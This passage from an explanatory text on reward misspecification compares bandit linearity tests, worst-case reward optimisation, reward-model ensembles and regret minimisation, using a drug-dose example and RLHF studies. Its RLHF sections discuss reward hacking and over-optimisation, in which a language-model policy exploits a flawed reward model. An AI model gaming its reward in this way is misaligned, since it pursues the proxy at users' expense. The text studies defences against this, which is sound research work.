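The test can miss a deviation in a single option, and Ghosh and colleagues prove that this problem is unavoidable. An algorithm that does as well as possible on linear problems must rarely try poor options. With enough options, it tries at least one of them only a few times. If that option's reward is changed so that it becomes the best, those few tries are unlikely to reveal the change, and the algorithm keeps trying it only rarely.

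A sudden drop in a drug's reward near the top of the dose range is also hard to detect. Suppose the options are whole-number doses from 0 to 10 units, with the dose and a constant as features. The test samples three different doses, and in 84 of the 165 possible combinations all three are at or below 8 units. The rewards for those three doses lie exactly on a line, so even with perfect measurements the algorithm has about a 51% chance of choosing the linear method.

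The number of samples also matters. In a test on Yahoo search data with 500 options, 50 features and rewards that weren't linear, the algorithm wrongly chose the linear method with 10 samples per option. With 70, it correctly switched to UCB, but only after 3,570 rounds of testing. A bandit also learns by trying its options for real, so nobody could use one to find a dangerous dose in patients.

### Acting on the worst case

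Another approach is to keep several reward models that fit the data equally well and choose the policy whose worst score among them is highest:

max over π, min over r in R of E_π[r(x)]

where R is the set of rewards under consideration. If all the judgements about the drug cover doses from 0 to 8, they can't distinguish between a reward that keeps rising, one that levels off and one that drops.

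| Dose | Straight line | Levels off at 8 | Drops above 8 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 10 | 10 | 8 | −20 | −20 |

The dose with the best worst-case reward is 8 units, which is the right dose. The designer only needs to include a candidate reward that drops above 8 units, without knowing how harmful an overdose is.

The worst-case rule also avoids the harm from the wrong sign in the driving example. Two rewards fit the three drivers: the linear reward, with a weight of −0.5 on smooth braking, and a reward with a step at one second and a weight of +0.5. For a two-second gap with ordinary braking, the linear reward is 2 and the step reward is 1. With smooth braking, both are 1.5. The worst-case rule therefore chooses smooth braking, even though the linear reward has the wrong sign.

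The set must include reward models with different forms. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five language reward models on the same data and scored each answer by the lowest of the five rewards. The models had the same form and differed only in their random starting values and the order of the data. Combined with a KL penalty of 0.01, this method prevented over-optimisation, whereas a single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2 and lost much more performance. But five straight lines fitted to doses from 0 to 8 would all score 10 units highest. Dai and colleagues found that ensembles of this kind still over-optimised in their tests, and suggest that all the members may score the same unfamiliar answers too highly.

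In *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024) let an adversary choose the reward model, but penalise choices that fit the comparisons badly. They prove that, with enough data, the resulting policy does nearly as well as any policy whose answers the data cover well. The proof assumes that the true reward is one of the models the adversary can choose. If those models are all linear, the guarantee doesn't cover a reward with a threshold.

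Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider every reward that has a given correlation ρ with the fitted one on the reference policy's behaviour. If the fitted reward r̂ is scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 there, the gain in true reward is at least

ρ·E_π[r̂] − √(1 − ρ²) · √(χ² − E_π[r̂]²)

measured in standard deviations of the true reward. The χ² term measures how far the new policy's behaviour departs from the reference policy's. Where the reference policy has no data, the true reward could be arbitrarily bad, so the worst-case policy should stay away.

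In the example with rare overdoses, ρ is 0.69. Among the KL-penalised policies, this bound is highest at λ ≈ 0.34, where the true reward is 5.66, slightly below its peak of 5.69. Developers don't normally know ρ, but the true reward isn't very sensitive to the assumed value here. Assuming ρ = 0.9 would move the stopping point to about 0.54, and the true reward would still be about 5.5.

They also tried a narrower set, in which the true reward is a weighted sum of known features with no negative weights. This makes the policy less cautious, but its advantage shrank when they tested it on rewards with other features.

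### What caution costs

If the true reward keeps rising to 10 units, a policy that stops at 8 loses 2 points. If the reward drops above 8, a policy that gives 10 units loses 28. Someone who considers only these two possibilities should choose 10 units only if they are more than 93% sure that the reward keeps rising. If an overdose were worth −1 instead of −20, 82% would be enough. Stopping at 8 therefore gives up little reward in the drug example, but caution could give up a lot if the harm were mild and the extra gain large.

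Results for worst-case scoring in language models vary. Coste and colleagues found that it matched or beat a single reward model at every penalty they tried. Dai and colleagues compared trained policies with the starting model, using GPT-4o as the judge. The policy trained with worst-case scoring won 52% of comparisons, compared with 47% for ordinary training and 62% for their own method.

Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found a larger drawback. The standard worst-case method they tested reached a peak true reward of 0.79, compared with 1.20 and 1.27 for two ordinary training methods. They propose minimising the worst-case regret instead. Regret is the gap in reward between the trained policy and the best policy for whichever reward turns out to be true. This method reached 1.43, as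 measured by a separate reward model.

Regret includes missed gains as well as harm, so minimizing it leads to less cautious policies. With the rising line and the sudden drop as the two possible rewards, the policy with the smallest worst-case regret gives 10 units to one patient in fifteen and 8 units to the rest. Its expected regret is about 1.9 points whichever reward is true. Such a mix may be a reasonable compromise between two styles of chatbot answer, but a doctor would choose the worst-case rule and give everyone 8 units.
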